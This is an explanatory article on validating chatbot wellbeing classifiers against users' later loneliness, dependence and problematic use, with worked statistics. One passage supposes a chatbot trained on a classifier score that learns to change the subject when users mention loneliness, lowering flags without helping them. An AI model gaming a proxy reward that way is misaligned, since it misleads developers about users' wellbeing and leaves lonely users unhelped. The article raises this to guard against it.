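# Validating conversation-level wellbeing classifiers against users' long-term outcomes

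## What it means to validate a wellbeing score

Chatbot companies and researchers who study chatbot use have language models label conversations for signs of loneliness, emotional reliance or healthy use. The labels are cheap and let a company survey millions of conversations without any employee reading one. But people usually want to use them to learn about the users themselves. Validating a label means finding out how well it tracks what happens in those users' lives.

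Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot most evenings, and in March a language model marks 40% of her conversations as emotionally reliant. The transcripts alone cannot show whether she will be lonelier in September, or more dependent on the chatbot, than a similar user with hardly any marked conversations. She may have been lonely long before she started using the chatbot, or she may write warmly to everyone and have a full social life. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concerning kind of reliance as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", wellbeing or obligations. Much of that definition concerns life away from the chat, which the language model can assess only from the user's own remarks.

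The labelling tool is a conversation classifier, a language model prompted to answer a fixed question about a conversation or a single message. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used 25 of these classifiers. One checks whether the chatbot's message uses a pet name such as "honey" and answers yes, no or unsure. Others check for different affective cues, which are signs that emotion plays a real part in the exchange; *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) gives empathy, affection and support as examples. A user's activation rate is the share of their conversations in which a classifier answers yes. In the case above, the rate is 40%, and it serves as her score.

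An outcome is something about the user that researchers measure outside the conversation, such as her score on a loneliness questionnaire or the hours she spends with other people. Another example is her emotional dependence on the chatbot, which questionnaires measure as distress at losing it and a feeling of needing it.

### Three uses of a score

The least demanding use of a wellbeing score is to describe a population. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Phang and colleagues also regarded their classifiers' results as descriptive statistics, not as precise accounts of individual interactions. A population estimate can be accurate even when many labels are wrong, as long as researchers know the classifier's error rate and it stays steady.

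Rare conditions make this harder, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures a great deal. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, are truly attached. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else will mark 1,350 attached users and 9,985 others. The apparent rate is 1.13%, more than seven times the true one. An analyst who knows both error rates can still recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the apparent rate and dividing by the difference between 90% and 1%, which gives 0.15%.

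No such correction exists when a company wants to flag individuals. Of the 11,335 users whom the imaginary classifier marks, only about one in eight is truly attached, and we can't tell from the calculation which ones they are. OpenAI draws the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company can add human judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, and trained reviewers examine the case before any alert goes out. A company can also combine evidence about one person from separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which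 are short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs and that ChatGPT consults in rare, high-risk situations. Both systems deal with acute danger, which a user may state outright. Emotional reliance is probably less obvious, and a flag meant to prevent later harm has to be right about the user's future as well as their present state.

Developers can also use a score to reward a model in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes doing this for a related problem, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree too readily. OpenAI had the model respond to conversations resembling real use, scored each response for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. The system card also describes emotional dependency as particularly challenging to measure, partly because it appeared to be rare.

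Using the score as a reward needs the strongest evidence of the three uses because training changes the conversations being scored, whereas describing or flagging users leaves the chatbot unchanged. Training pushes the chatbot toward whatever raises the score, which may include behavior that doesn't help users. For example, a chatbot that changed the subject whenever a user mentioned being lonely would lower the activation rate of a loneliness classifier without making the user any less lonely. The score would then be a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that developers train a model to raise in place of the outcome they want, and it would no longer track that outcome. A newly trained chatbot is also a new context for the classifier, so earlier evidence of validity may not carry over. *Position* (2025), a paper that treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement,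 makes the general point that a measure well supported in one context needs fresh examination in the next.

In *Position*, a separate paper, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for chatbots optimized for long-term wellbeing and put the uses in a similar order. They propose asking willing users days or weeks later how things turned out, and using the replies first for evaluation and only "where validated" for training. Of the training signals they consider, the easiest to collect are markers that a grader can score on a single response, such as whether it invites the user to take another person's perspective. They accept that these markers still need to be checked against outcomes that matter.

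A developer does not seem to need outcome data to train a chatbot against flattery, because flattery is a fault in an adviser whatever its effects. The developer may then claim to have built a less flattering chatbot, but claiming that its users are better off requires evidence about those users.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

Agreement with human raters comes first. The procedure in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, is typical, although its classifiers sorted chats by purpose and not by wellbeing. One of the researchers labelled about 50 conversations per country by hand, following the definitions in the classifier's prompt and without seeing the classifier's answers. The team then computed how often the two sets of labels matched. Raw agreement can mislead when a label is rare: if 5% of conversations are emotionally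 reliant, a classifier that always answers no will agree with the rater 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the classifier that always answers no.

A good kappa means that the classifier labels transcripts much as a careful person would. It doesn't show that the person is right about the user, because both have seen the same text. Many validations still stop there. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed papers in leading journals that used language models for measurement and found that by far the most common check was comparison with existing labels. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence. In one of their examples, a classifier labels survey answers for how safe people feel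 in their neighborhood, and a researcher could check those labels against whether the street lamps there work, which is evidence from outside the text.

Tests of concurrent validity use this sort of outside fact. Researchers give the woman in the example, and many users like her, a loneliness questionnaire in the same month that the classifier scores their conversations, then check whether the two sets of scores agree. If they do, the activation rate carries some information about how lonely people are now. This can support a claim such as "loneliness is more common among users of the voice mode", which agreement with raters cannot support. It does not show whether the conversations came before or after the loneliness.

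Predictive validity requires the outcome to be measured after the conversations being scored. For example, a classifier might score conversations from March and be tested against a questionnaire given in September. Desai and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any correlation with an outside quantity that the measure ought to relate to, so a claim of predictive validity in this literature does not always involve a forecast. People who are lonely in March tend to be lonely in September, so a classifier that only detects current loneliness will also seem to predict later loneliness. The score should therefore also have incremental validity, meaning that it improves a forecast that already uses simpler facts, such as the user's starting loneliness and minutes of use. A company that wants to flag people at risk should ask for this, since otherwise a short questionnaire or a usage timer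 would work as well.

The hardest test is to change the score by changing the model, then see whether the outcome changes too. A company could build a version of its chatbot whose users' conversations the classifier flags less often for emotional reliance, randomly assign users to the old or new version, and measure loneliness and dependence some months later. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. If the new version reduces both the flags and dependence, the company has some reason to treat the score as a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome. If the flags fall but dependence doesn't, the new version has changed how people write to the chatbot and little else. A score could pass every test of prediction and still fail this one. Passing with one change to the model also wouldn't guarantee passing with the next, which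 might lower the score in a different way.

### Correlations at different levels

Two studies can both report that a score "correlates with loneliness" and mean quite different things.

A between-user correlation compares different people. Suppose Ana has an activation rate of 10% and a loneliness score of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, while Ben has a rate of 40% and a loneliness score of 3. If most pairs of users differ in this way, the between-user correlation is positive. A within-user correlation compares each person with themselves at other times. Perhaps in weeks when Ana or Ben confides in the chatbot more than usual, their activation rate rises by ten percentage points and their loneliness score falls by 0.2. The within-user correlation is then negative. Both correlations can hold because lonely people may turn to the chatbot more and also get some relief from it. An analyst who pooled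 all the weeks would mostly see the difference between Ana and Ben.

Comparing people with themselves controls for whatever is constant about them, such as temperament or living alone, but not for events. A divorce could raise both Ben's loneliness and his activation rate in the same month, without either affecting the other. The comparison also requires measuring both the score and the outcome repeatedly. Phang and colleagues, for instance, fitted a trend line to each heavy user's daily activation rate, but a trend in the score alone does not show whether the score correlates with an outcome.

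Training depends on a different comparison, between alternative responses to the same user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes this process for the company's chatbot, Claude, which wrote two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios about relationships. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. This kind of grading has to separate better responses from worse ones for the same user, so knowing that users with high scores tend to be lonelier than users with low ones doesn't help. A classifier could be excellent at distinguishing between users and still be unable to tell which of two responses would do a particular user more good.

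This correlation is also the hardest to observe. A real user normally acts on only one of the two responses, so nobody learns what the other would have led to, and an invented scenario has no real user to follow. Anthropic acknowledges a related limit, that transcripts do not show whom people would have asked instead of Claude or what they did afterwards. Random assignment avoids this problem by comparing groups of users, so changing the model is the only one of the four tests that is directly relevant to reward.

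### How to read the numbers

Studies in this field report most of their evidence using four statistics. Each depends on the ranking of users or on the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of users' values from the average. None depends on the units of a particular questionnaire.

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If activation rate and loneliness correlate at r = 0.3, users whose activation rate is one standard deviation above average will on average be 0.3 standard deviations lonelier than the average user. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in loneliness that can be predicted from activation rate, here 9%. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 60% of the users in the top half for activation rate will also be in the lonelier half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

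A standardized coefficient, often written β, comes from a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome from several facts at once. It is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. With a single predictor it equals r. With more it can be far smaller. Suppose the activation rate in March correlates at 0.30 with loneliness in September and at 0.40 with loneliness in March, and the two loneliness scores correlate at 0.70. Once March loneliness is in the formula, the coefficient for the activation rate is

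β = (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.02.

A respectable correlation has fallen almost to zero because the score mostly duplicated information from the first questionnaire. The score in this example has predictive validity but almost no incremental validity.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If users of the old chatbot average 2.2 on the loneliness scale, users of the new one average 2.1, and the standard deviation is 0.5, then d = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At d = 0.2 the groups overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen user of the old chatbot will be lonelier than a randomly chosen user of the new one about 56% of the time.

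AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups, such as people who later become dependent on the chatbot and people who do not. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person from the first group has a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the second, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because each comparison uses one person from each group, AUROC does not depend on how rare the condition is. The imaginary classifier that catches 90% of attached users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest has an AUROC of about 0.95, even though seven of every eight people it flags are false alarms.

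## How a conversation becomes a score for a user

EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers from Phang and colleagues, produces 25 activation rates from a user's chat history. These rates depend on the questions in the classifiers, the messages they cover and how the analyst adds up the answers. Some of these choices can give two similar users very different scores.

### From messages to an activation rate

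The team based the questions on published research and on material such as the red teaming of GPT-4o, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior from a model. A filter first discards conversations that aren't in English. Five top-level classifiers then examine each remaining conversation as a whole, one each for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence on the chatbot.

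The other twenty are sub-classifiers, which detect narrower cues. Twelve apply to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's, and two to an exchange, meaning a user's message and the reply to it. One question about user messages is "Is the user actively seeking emotional support or comfort from the AI assistant?" Another is "Does the user express a fear of addiction?" One question about the chatbot's messages is "Does the assistant's message claim that it has sentience?" Some questions include sample phrases, such as "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends" in the question about preferring the chatbot to humans for emotional discussions.

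Each question goes into the same prompt template, along with a stretch of conversation. The last message is marked as the one to classify, and the earlier messages serve only as context. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should disregard any fiction the user wants help writing and may answer no when a message is too short to judge. The model answers yes, no or unsure.

A sub-classifier runs only if at least one top-level classifier linked to it returns yes. Otherwise the system records a no without running it. This saves a lot of computing because many ChatGPT conversations contain little emotion. Phang and colleagues made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations from ordinary use, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25. But a sub-classifier can't find a cue in a conversation that the top-level classifiers missed. If they detect 80% of the conversations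 in which users seek support, and the sub-classifier detects 90% of those, the system finds only 72% of all support-seeking conversations.

When a sub-classifier does run, it checks every relevant message, and one positive result marks the whole conversation. The woman whose activation rate was 40% in March might have had 20 conversations that month and sent one emotionally reliant message in each of eight. Her score would be the same if every message she sent in those eight conversations had been emotionally reliant.

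The team applied this message-by-message version to a four-week trial with 981 participants. For ordinary ChatGPT use, they gave the model each whole conversation and had it answer each question once. Activation rates from the trial and from ordinary use are therefore slightly different measurements, even when the classifier has the same name.

The team later wrote a second version, EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers. Each has criteria that clarify its question, and an analyst can also ask the question in several optional wordings to reduce false alarms. The second version has no top-level filter, so it takes more computation to run, and the team used it only on the trial. They published the prompts for both versions so other researchers can reuse the questions, but Phang and colleagues warn that accuracy depends on which language model answers them.

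### Longer conversations collect more false alarms

Because one yes marks the whole conversation, errors are more likely to affect long conversations than short ones. Suppose a classifier gives a false yes for 1% of messages, and the errors are independent. A conversation of n messages with no real cue will then be marked with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for 10 messages and 39.5% for 50. Real errors probably cluster, since a user's sarcastic style may cause repeated errors, and clustering would make this probability rise less steeply with length.

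Phang and colleagues propose a correction. Imagine drawing K messages at random from a long conversation, where K is the length of a standard conversation, and working out how often the draw would include at least one yes. If the conversation has N messages and the classifier answered yes to m of them, the adjusted score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The fraction is the chance that the draw misses every yes. A conversation with fewer than K messages keeps its original score of 0 or 1.

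If a conversation has 50 messages with one yes, and K is 10, the draw leaves out 40 messages and so misses the yes with probability 40/50 = 0.8. The adjusted score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whereas the original rule would give 1. With five yeses, the adjusted score would be 0.69.

The next table shows the average score that a conversation with no real cues would receive under each rule, still assuming a 1% error rate per message.

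| Messages in the conversation | Original rule | Adjusted score, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.6% |

The correction holds the effect of false alarms in a long conversation at the level of a 10-message one, but it does not remove them. It also reduces the weight of real cues, because the formula treats a correct yes and a mistaken one alike. If a user writes once, in 50 messages otherwise about cooking, that they can't get through a day without the chatbot, the conversation scores only 0.2.

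The bias matters most when heavy users also have longer conversations, as they did in the trial. Suppose two people never show any emotional reliance, but one has conversations of 10 messages and the other has conversations of 50. Under the original rule, their activation rates would be about 10% and 40%. Across many such users, the activation rate would rise with time spent on the chatbot. If heavy users also tend to be more dependent on the chatbot, the classifier would appear to detect dependence when it was partly measuring conversation length. Including minutes of use in the regression would remove only some of this error, because two people can spend the same number of minutes in many short conversations or a few long ones.

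When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to trial participants grouped by usage time, the pattern stayed much the same, but the scores of the heaviest users fell relative to the rest. Conversation length therefore seems to explain part of the gap between heavy and light users. The correction may also have removed some real cues, since a long conversation gives a user more chances to confide. The main results use the unadjusted scores, which the team considered simpler to interpret.

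### Counting by message or by conversation

An analyst can avoid the length bias by scoring each user on the share of their messages in which the classifier answers yes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports the same trial in more detail, uses this method. If the classifier wrongly answers yes for 1% of messages, a user with no real cues scores about 1%, however long their conversations are.

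Changing the unit also changes which users score highest. Suppose Carla has ten conversations of 20 messages each and seeks support in one message per conversation. Dan has nine practical conversations of four messages each, and one conversation of 100 messages after a bereavement, 20 of which seek support. Counting conversations gives Carla a score of 100% and Dan 10%, while counting messages gives Carla 5% (10 of 200) and Dan about 15% (20 of 136). Their order reverses even though the labels are the same, so a classifier's scores might correlate with loneliness under one method and not under the other.

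Which method is better depends on the purpose. A rate per conversation measures how regularly someone turns to the chatbot for support, and a rate per message measures what share of their messages are for support. Regularity might be the better guide to dependence, but that would need testing against an outcome.

Rates per message also depend on whether people type or speak. Phang and colleagues point out that someone typing may put several questions into one message, while someone speaking may ask them one at a time. One appeal for comfort would then be a smaller share of the speaker's messages than of the typist's. Counting flagged conversations instead can inflate the speaker's score, because each extra message is another chance for a false alarm.

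The unit also makes a large difference to company-wide figures. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, compared with 0.15% of weekly users. The second figure is five times the first, so quoting only one could make the problem seem larger or smaller.

### Checking the labels against people

Researchers have compared labels like these with human judgment in several ways, but none of the checks described here involves a later outcome. EmoClassifiers has the least published evidence. Phang and colleagues tested each first-version classifier on a small internal set of example conversations and gave each second-version classifier its own validation set. Their paper reports no error rates for either version, so an outside researcher would have to label a new set of conversations before correcting an activation rate for misses and false alarms.

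OpenAI's emotional-reliance category comes from a taxonomy, the company's term for a detailed guide to the features of sensitive conversations and how the model should respond in them. OpenAI reviews its definitions with outside experts. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the work OpenAI described in October 2025. The psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from different models to serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

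How good that agreement is depends on how often the clinicians called a response undesirable. If each did so for half of the responses, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each did so for only a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair.

More importantly, the clinicians were judging the chatbot's responses, not the users' state. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to "real people". A clinician can judge whether the reply gently encourages other relationships, but the user's remark doesn't show whether they have any. The agreement figures therefore don't show whether OpenAI has labelled the right 0.15% of users.

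The same is true of the automated grades in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on difficult conversations it had chosen because they indicated emotional reliance. The August 2025 version scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976, where 1 would mean that every response complied with OpenAI's guidelines. Because the conversations were already selected for emotional reliance, the scores don't measure how well a classifier would find such conversations in ordinary use.

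Anthropic's researchers published a fuller check of their labels in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They looked for disempowerment potential in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. This is the risk that a conversation will leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgments or take actions that don't fit their own values. Three of their scales measure this potential, and four others cover conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including attachment to the chatbot and reliance on it.

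The labels are levels of severity. For reliance, habitual checking counts as mild, distress when the chatbot is unavailable as moderate, and an inability to function without it as severe. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the levels. To check them, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Claude chose the same level as the person 74.3% of the time and came within one level 96.3% of the time.

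The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". A one-level error can also change the study's results, because many of its counts include moderate and severe cases but not mild ones. Each scale had only 50 ratings, so an exact-match rate of about 75% on any one scale has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. Because there was only one human rater, the study could not measure how often two people would have agreed.

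The 50 conversations were also atypical. They came from chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and Sharma and colleagues included extra cases that an initial classifier had labeled severe. This was reasonable, since a random sample of 50 would probably have contained no severe cases. But the labels' accuracy could be quite different on ordinary conversations.

Like EmoClassifiersV1, the Claude system starts with a filter to save computing. Here, the researchers tested the filter, a smaller model, on 5,000 conversations, and it discarded about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The test compared one model with another, so it would not reveal cases that both missed. The researchers also found some plain mistakes in the labels. For example, a classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as a superior also flagged users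 who required Claude to call them "Master".

Even an accurate label depends on what users choose to write. In conversations that users rated thumbs up or down, signs of vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, had become more comfortable talking about their vulnerability, or were different people from those who had left feedback before. They did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

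Sharma and colleagues looked within conversations for signs that harm had already happened. They found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message that Claude had drafted. They think this is probably an undercount, because a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. Of these checks, this one comes closest to measuring an outcome, but it still relies on the transcript.

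Another approach starts from an established questionnaire. In *Why Are We Lonely?*, Kim, Paek and colleagues (2026) adapted the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which people normally fill in about themselves, so that a language model could apply it to Reddit posts by caregivers and non-caregivers. With the help of three nursing professors, they rewrote the items in the third person, as in "The author is unhappy doing so many things alone." They dropped five of the 20 items as too hard for an outsider to judge. GPT-5 answered each of the other 15 with yes (1), no (−1) or not judgeable (0), and the sum is the post's loneliness score.

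GPT-5 matched a student's labels on 76% of items in 29 caregivers' posts and on 80% of items in 31 posts by others. A typical post therefore had three or four mismatches among its 15 items. GPT-5 did worst on items the student labelled "no", matching only 63% of them in the caregivers' posts and 47% in the others. A "no" means the post contains evidence against loneliness, such as contented time with friends. Each time GPT-5 misses this evidence and answers "not judgeable", the post's loneliness score rises by a point.

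Kim and colleagues had also selected the 60 posts for their high loneliness scores, so the test shows little about how well GPT-5 would distinguish lonely people from others. The people who wrote the posts did not fill in the UCLA scale themselves, and their answers might have differed from the student's labels.

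## How loneliness, dependence and life outcomes are measured

All 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial completed self-report questionnaires, so researchers can compare the classifiers' labels with evidence from outside the transcripts. The trial had four main outcomes, and Fang and colleagues list every question. A participant's score on each scale is the average of their answers, after reversing the scores for items worded in the opposite direction.

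| Outcome | Items | Range | Sample item | First average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (ULS-8) | 8 | 1–4 | "There is no one I can turn to" | 2.22 (0.77) |
| Socialization (LSNS-6) | 6 | 0–5 | Number of friends seen or heard from since last week | 3.23 (0.92) |
| Emotional dependence (part of the ADS-9) | 5 | 1–5 | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 1.45 (0.73) |
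| Problematic use (PCUS) | 11 | 1–5 | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" | 1.20 (0.35) |

Participants first answered the loneliness and socialization questions before the trial began. They first answered the other two sets of questions after a week with the chatbot, so the starting level includes any dependence that formed in the first few days.

### What the four scales ask

The ULS-8 is a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People rate how often each statement applies to them, from never (1) to often (4). Most items describe a feeling, such as being left out, but one is "I am an outgoing person", which is closer to a personality trait, so four weeks with a chatbot would probably not change people's answers much on that item.

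The LSNS-6, or Lubben Social Network Scale, has six questions, three about relatives and three about friends. Participants answer each with a number of people, scored from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more). Four of the questions cover how many people the participant could confide in or call on for help. Only two cover recent contact, and these count anyone the participant has seen or heard from, including online friends, so someone who replaced weekly dinners with occasional texts could keep the same score.

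The dependence questions come from the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), which measures dependence on another person. Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) tested the scale on 762 people, including a clinical group of 212 with emotional dependence, and found two subscales, "submission" (giving way to the other person) and "craving" (an urgent need for them). Fang and colleagues used only the five craving items and replaced the other person with the chatbot. Phang and colleagues call the measure simply ADS-9, so someone who read only their paper would assume that participants answered all nine items. A user who defers to the chatbot without craving it, as some people in Anthropic's disempowerment study seemed to, could score low on the five craving items.

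Evidence that the scale works for human relationships does not show that it works for chatbots. One item reads "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness", but it is unclear what distance means for software that answers at any hour. Other researchers adapted the same kind of scale more heavily for a survey of adolescents. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* describes how they rewrote items that still sounded romantic and had five experts rate the results for relevance and clarity. In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) instead developed a five-item scale with 5,855 participants to distinguish emotional dependence from time spent and from use for tasks.

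The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale covers compulsive use and related problems, such as lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down. The *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026) tested a Turkish version on 301 adults and found that the 11 items formed a single factor, meaning that the answers rise and fall together enough to justify averaging them. It is less clear what the average measures. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and note that the scale's developers modelled it on the criteria for internet gaming disorder. The reviewers object that such scales tend to assume that heavy AI use resembles gaming or gambling, when researchers should test whether it does.

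Some questions also overlap with the measures researchers use to predict the answers. A person whose chatbot use grows each week should agree that they "progressively spend more time" on it, so part of any correlation between minutes of use and problematic use follows from the wording. Classifiers can have a similar problem. If a user tells the chatbot that they fear they are addicted, and then reports the same worry on a questionnaire, the agreement shows that the user is consistent, not that the classifier has detected a harm the user hadn't already noticed.

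### Most participants started near the bottom

The lowest possible score for both dependence and problematic use is 1, and the initial averages were 1.45 and 1.20 respectively. A participant who answers 1 to nine of the problematic-use items and 2 to the other two scores 1.18, about average for the trial. Because problematic-use scores averaged 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.35, fewer than 4% of participants, or fewer than 40 people, can have scored 3 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution.

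Psychologists call this clustering of scores at the bottom of the scale a floor effect, and the strong wording of the items probably contributes to it. A participant who would not notice if the chatbot disappeared and one who would miss it a little will both disagree that losing it would be unbearable, so both will score 1. If a classifier correctly ranked the second participant as more reliant, its correlation with the questionnaire would not improve. That correlation then depends mostly on a few dozen high scorers, and a handful of careless answers could change it noticeably.

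The floor also hides improvement, because a person who starts at the minimum score of 1 cannot score lower even if they become less dependent. Loneliness scores have more room to move in both directions. Their average was about 1.6 standard deviations above the minimum, compared with about 0.6 for dependence and problematic use.

The trial's recruitment may explain some of this. Participants were paid volunteers told to chat for at least five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika. Scores would probably vary more among people who had sought out a companion chatbot, so a weak correlation in this trial would not rule out a stronger one in that group.

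### How measurement error limits a correlation

Even a scale without a floor measures people imperfectly. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people, with the rest being error. For a questionnaire, error includes misread questions and an unusually bad day. For an activation rate, it also includes chance differences in which conversations a user happened to have that month. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

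observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome).

Suppose an activation rate has a reliability of 0.6 and a loneliness questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9. Even if the two underlying quantities were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73. A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.29.

Researchers can make an activation rate more reliable by scoring more conversations. With k times as many, and assuming that the extra conversations are as informative as the first ones, a reliability of ρ becomes

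kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If 10 conversations give a reliability of 0.6, 40 conversations would give about 0.86. A classifier may therefore appear to work better for heavy users than for light users only because it averages more conversations for each heavy user.

A noisy questionnaire makes a classifier look worse than it is, and a researcher who knows the questionnaire's reliability can reasonably correct for that. Correcting for noise in the classifier's score as well would overstate how well the classifier works in practice, because a company that flags users has to act on the noisy score.

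The formula can also fail in the other direction. If a bad week affects both what a person types and how they answer the questionnaire, the errors are correlated, and the observed correlation may be higher than the person's lasting traits would justify.

### Why change is harder to predict than level

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot makes people lonelier needs to predict changes in loneliness. The simplest measure of change is the later score minus the earlier one, but this difference can be very unreliable even when both questionnaires are good.

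Suppose each questionnaire has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.90, so that 0.10 of its variance is error, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.85. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.85 = 0.30. The two errors don't cancel, so together they contribute 0.20, leaving 0.10 for real change. The reliability of the difference is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. The general formula, for two measurements with the same variance and reliability, is

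reliability of change = (reliability − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the first and second measurements. Most of what people felt at the start they still feel at the end, so the subtraction removes most of the real differences and keeps all of the error.

For a classifier with a reliability of 0.6, the highest correlation it could show with this change in loneliness is √(0.6 × 0.33), or about 0.45, compared with 0.73 for the level of loneliness. A true correlation of 0.3 with the change would be observed as about 0.13, which is less than 2% of the variance. An observed correlation of that size could reflect a weak relationship, or a moderate one that the instruments can barely detect.

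A correlation of 0.85 is realistic for the trial's loneliness scale. Starting loneliness and a few other facts accounted for 75% of the variance in final loneliness, which suggests that the first and last scores correlated at about 0.86. The equivalent correlation for dependence is about 0.71. The lower correlation could mean that people's dependence really changed more over the month, which would make the change easier to predict, or that the dependence scale is less reliable, which would make the change harder to predict.

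The trial's main analysis avoided subtraction. Fang and colleagues predicted each final score with the starting score as one of the predictors. That approach has its own weakness, because the first questionnaire also contains error and adjusting for it leaves some of the real starting differences in place. Imagine a classifier that detects how lonely people are at the start and nothing else. Its scores correlate at 0.40 with the first questionnaire. If the questionnaires have the reliabilities above, its scores will correlate at about 0.378 with the final one, and the regression coefficient will be

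β = (0.378 − 0.40 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.045.

This classifier has no information about change, yet in a sample of 981 a coefficient of that size would be statistically significant by the usual test more than half the time. A small positive coefficient after adjusting for starting loneliness is therefore weak evidence of incremental validity.

### Why the loneliest users seem to improve

People with extreme scores on one occasion tend to have less extreme scores on the next, even if nothing has helped or harmed them. This is called regression to the mean. The people who score highest on a loneliness questionnaire include some who are always very lonely and some who filled it in during a bad week. Those who had a bad week will usually score lower next time, which lowers the whole group's average.

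In Fang and colleagues' regression, a woman of average age and average chatbot use who typed to the chatbot about topics of her own choice has an expected final loneliness score of 3.28 if she started at 3.5, and 1.09 if she started at 1. The loneliest participants seem to have become less lonely, and the least lonely slightly lonelier. Participants who began with the most social contact also tended to have less by the end. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean or the limits of the scales could explain these patterns.

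Regression to the mean affects groups selected for high or low scores, but it would not by itself change the average of an unselected sample. It is most likely to mislead when a company selects users for high scores and then checks whether they got better.

Suppose a company sends a message encouraging breaks to users whose activation rate is two standard deviations above average. If the rate has a reliability of 0.6 and nobody's habits change, those users will average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean the next month, and the message will seem to have worked very well. To find its real effect, the company could send it to a random half of the high scorers and compare them with the other half, whose scores would fall by about the same amount without the message.

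A milder form of this problem may affect the heavy users in Phang and colleagues' study. People entered that group on a day when they were among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Most classifiers' activation rates then stayed level or fell for most people. Some of the falls may have occurred because people entered the group when their use was unusually intense.

### Outcomes that researchers seldom measure

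Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, almost all relied on surveys and only one used an observation rubric. Most measured people only once, and more than half recruited college or university students. A chatbot could plausibly affect a person's job, marriage or willingness to see a doctor, but studies like these would rarely record such effects.

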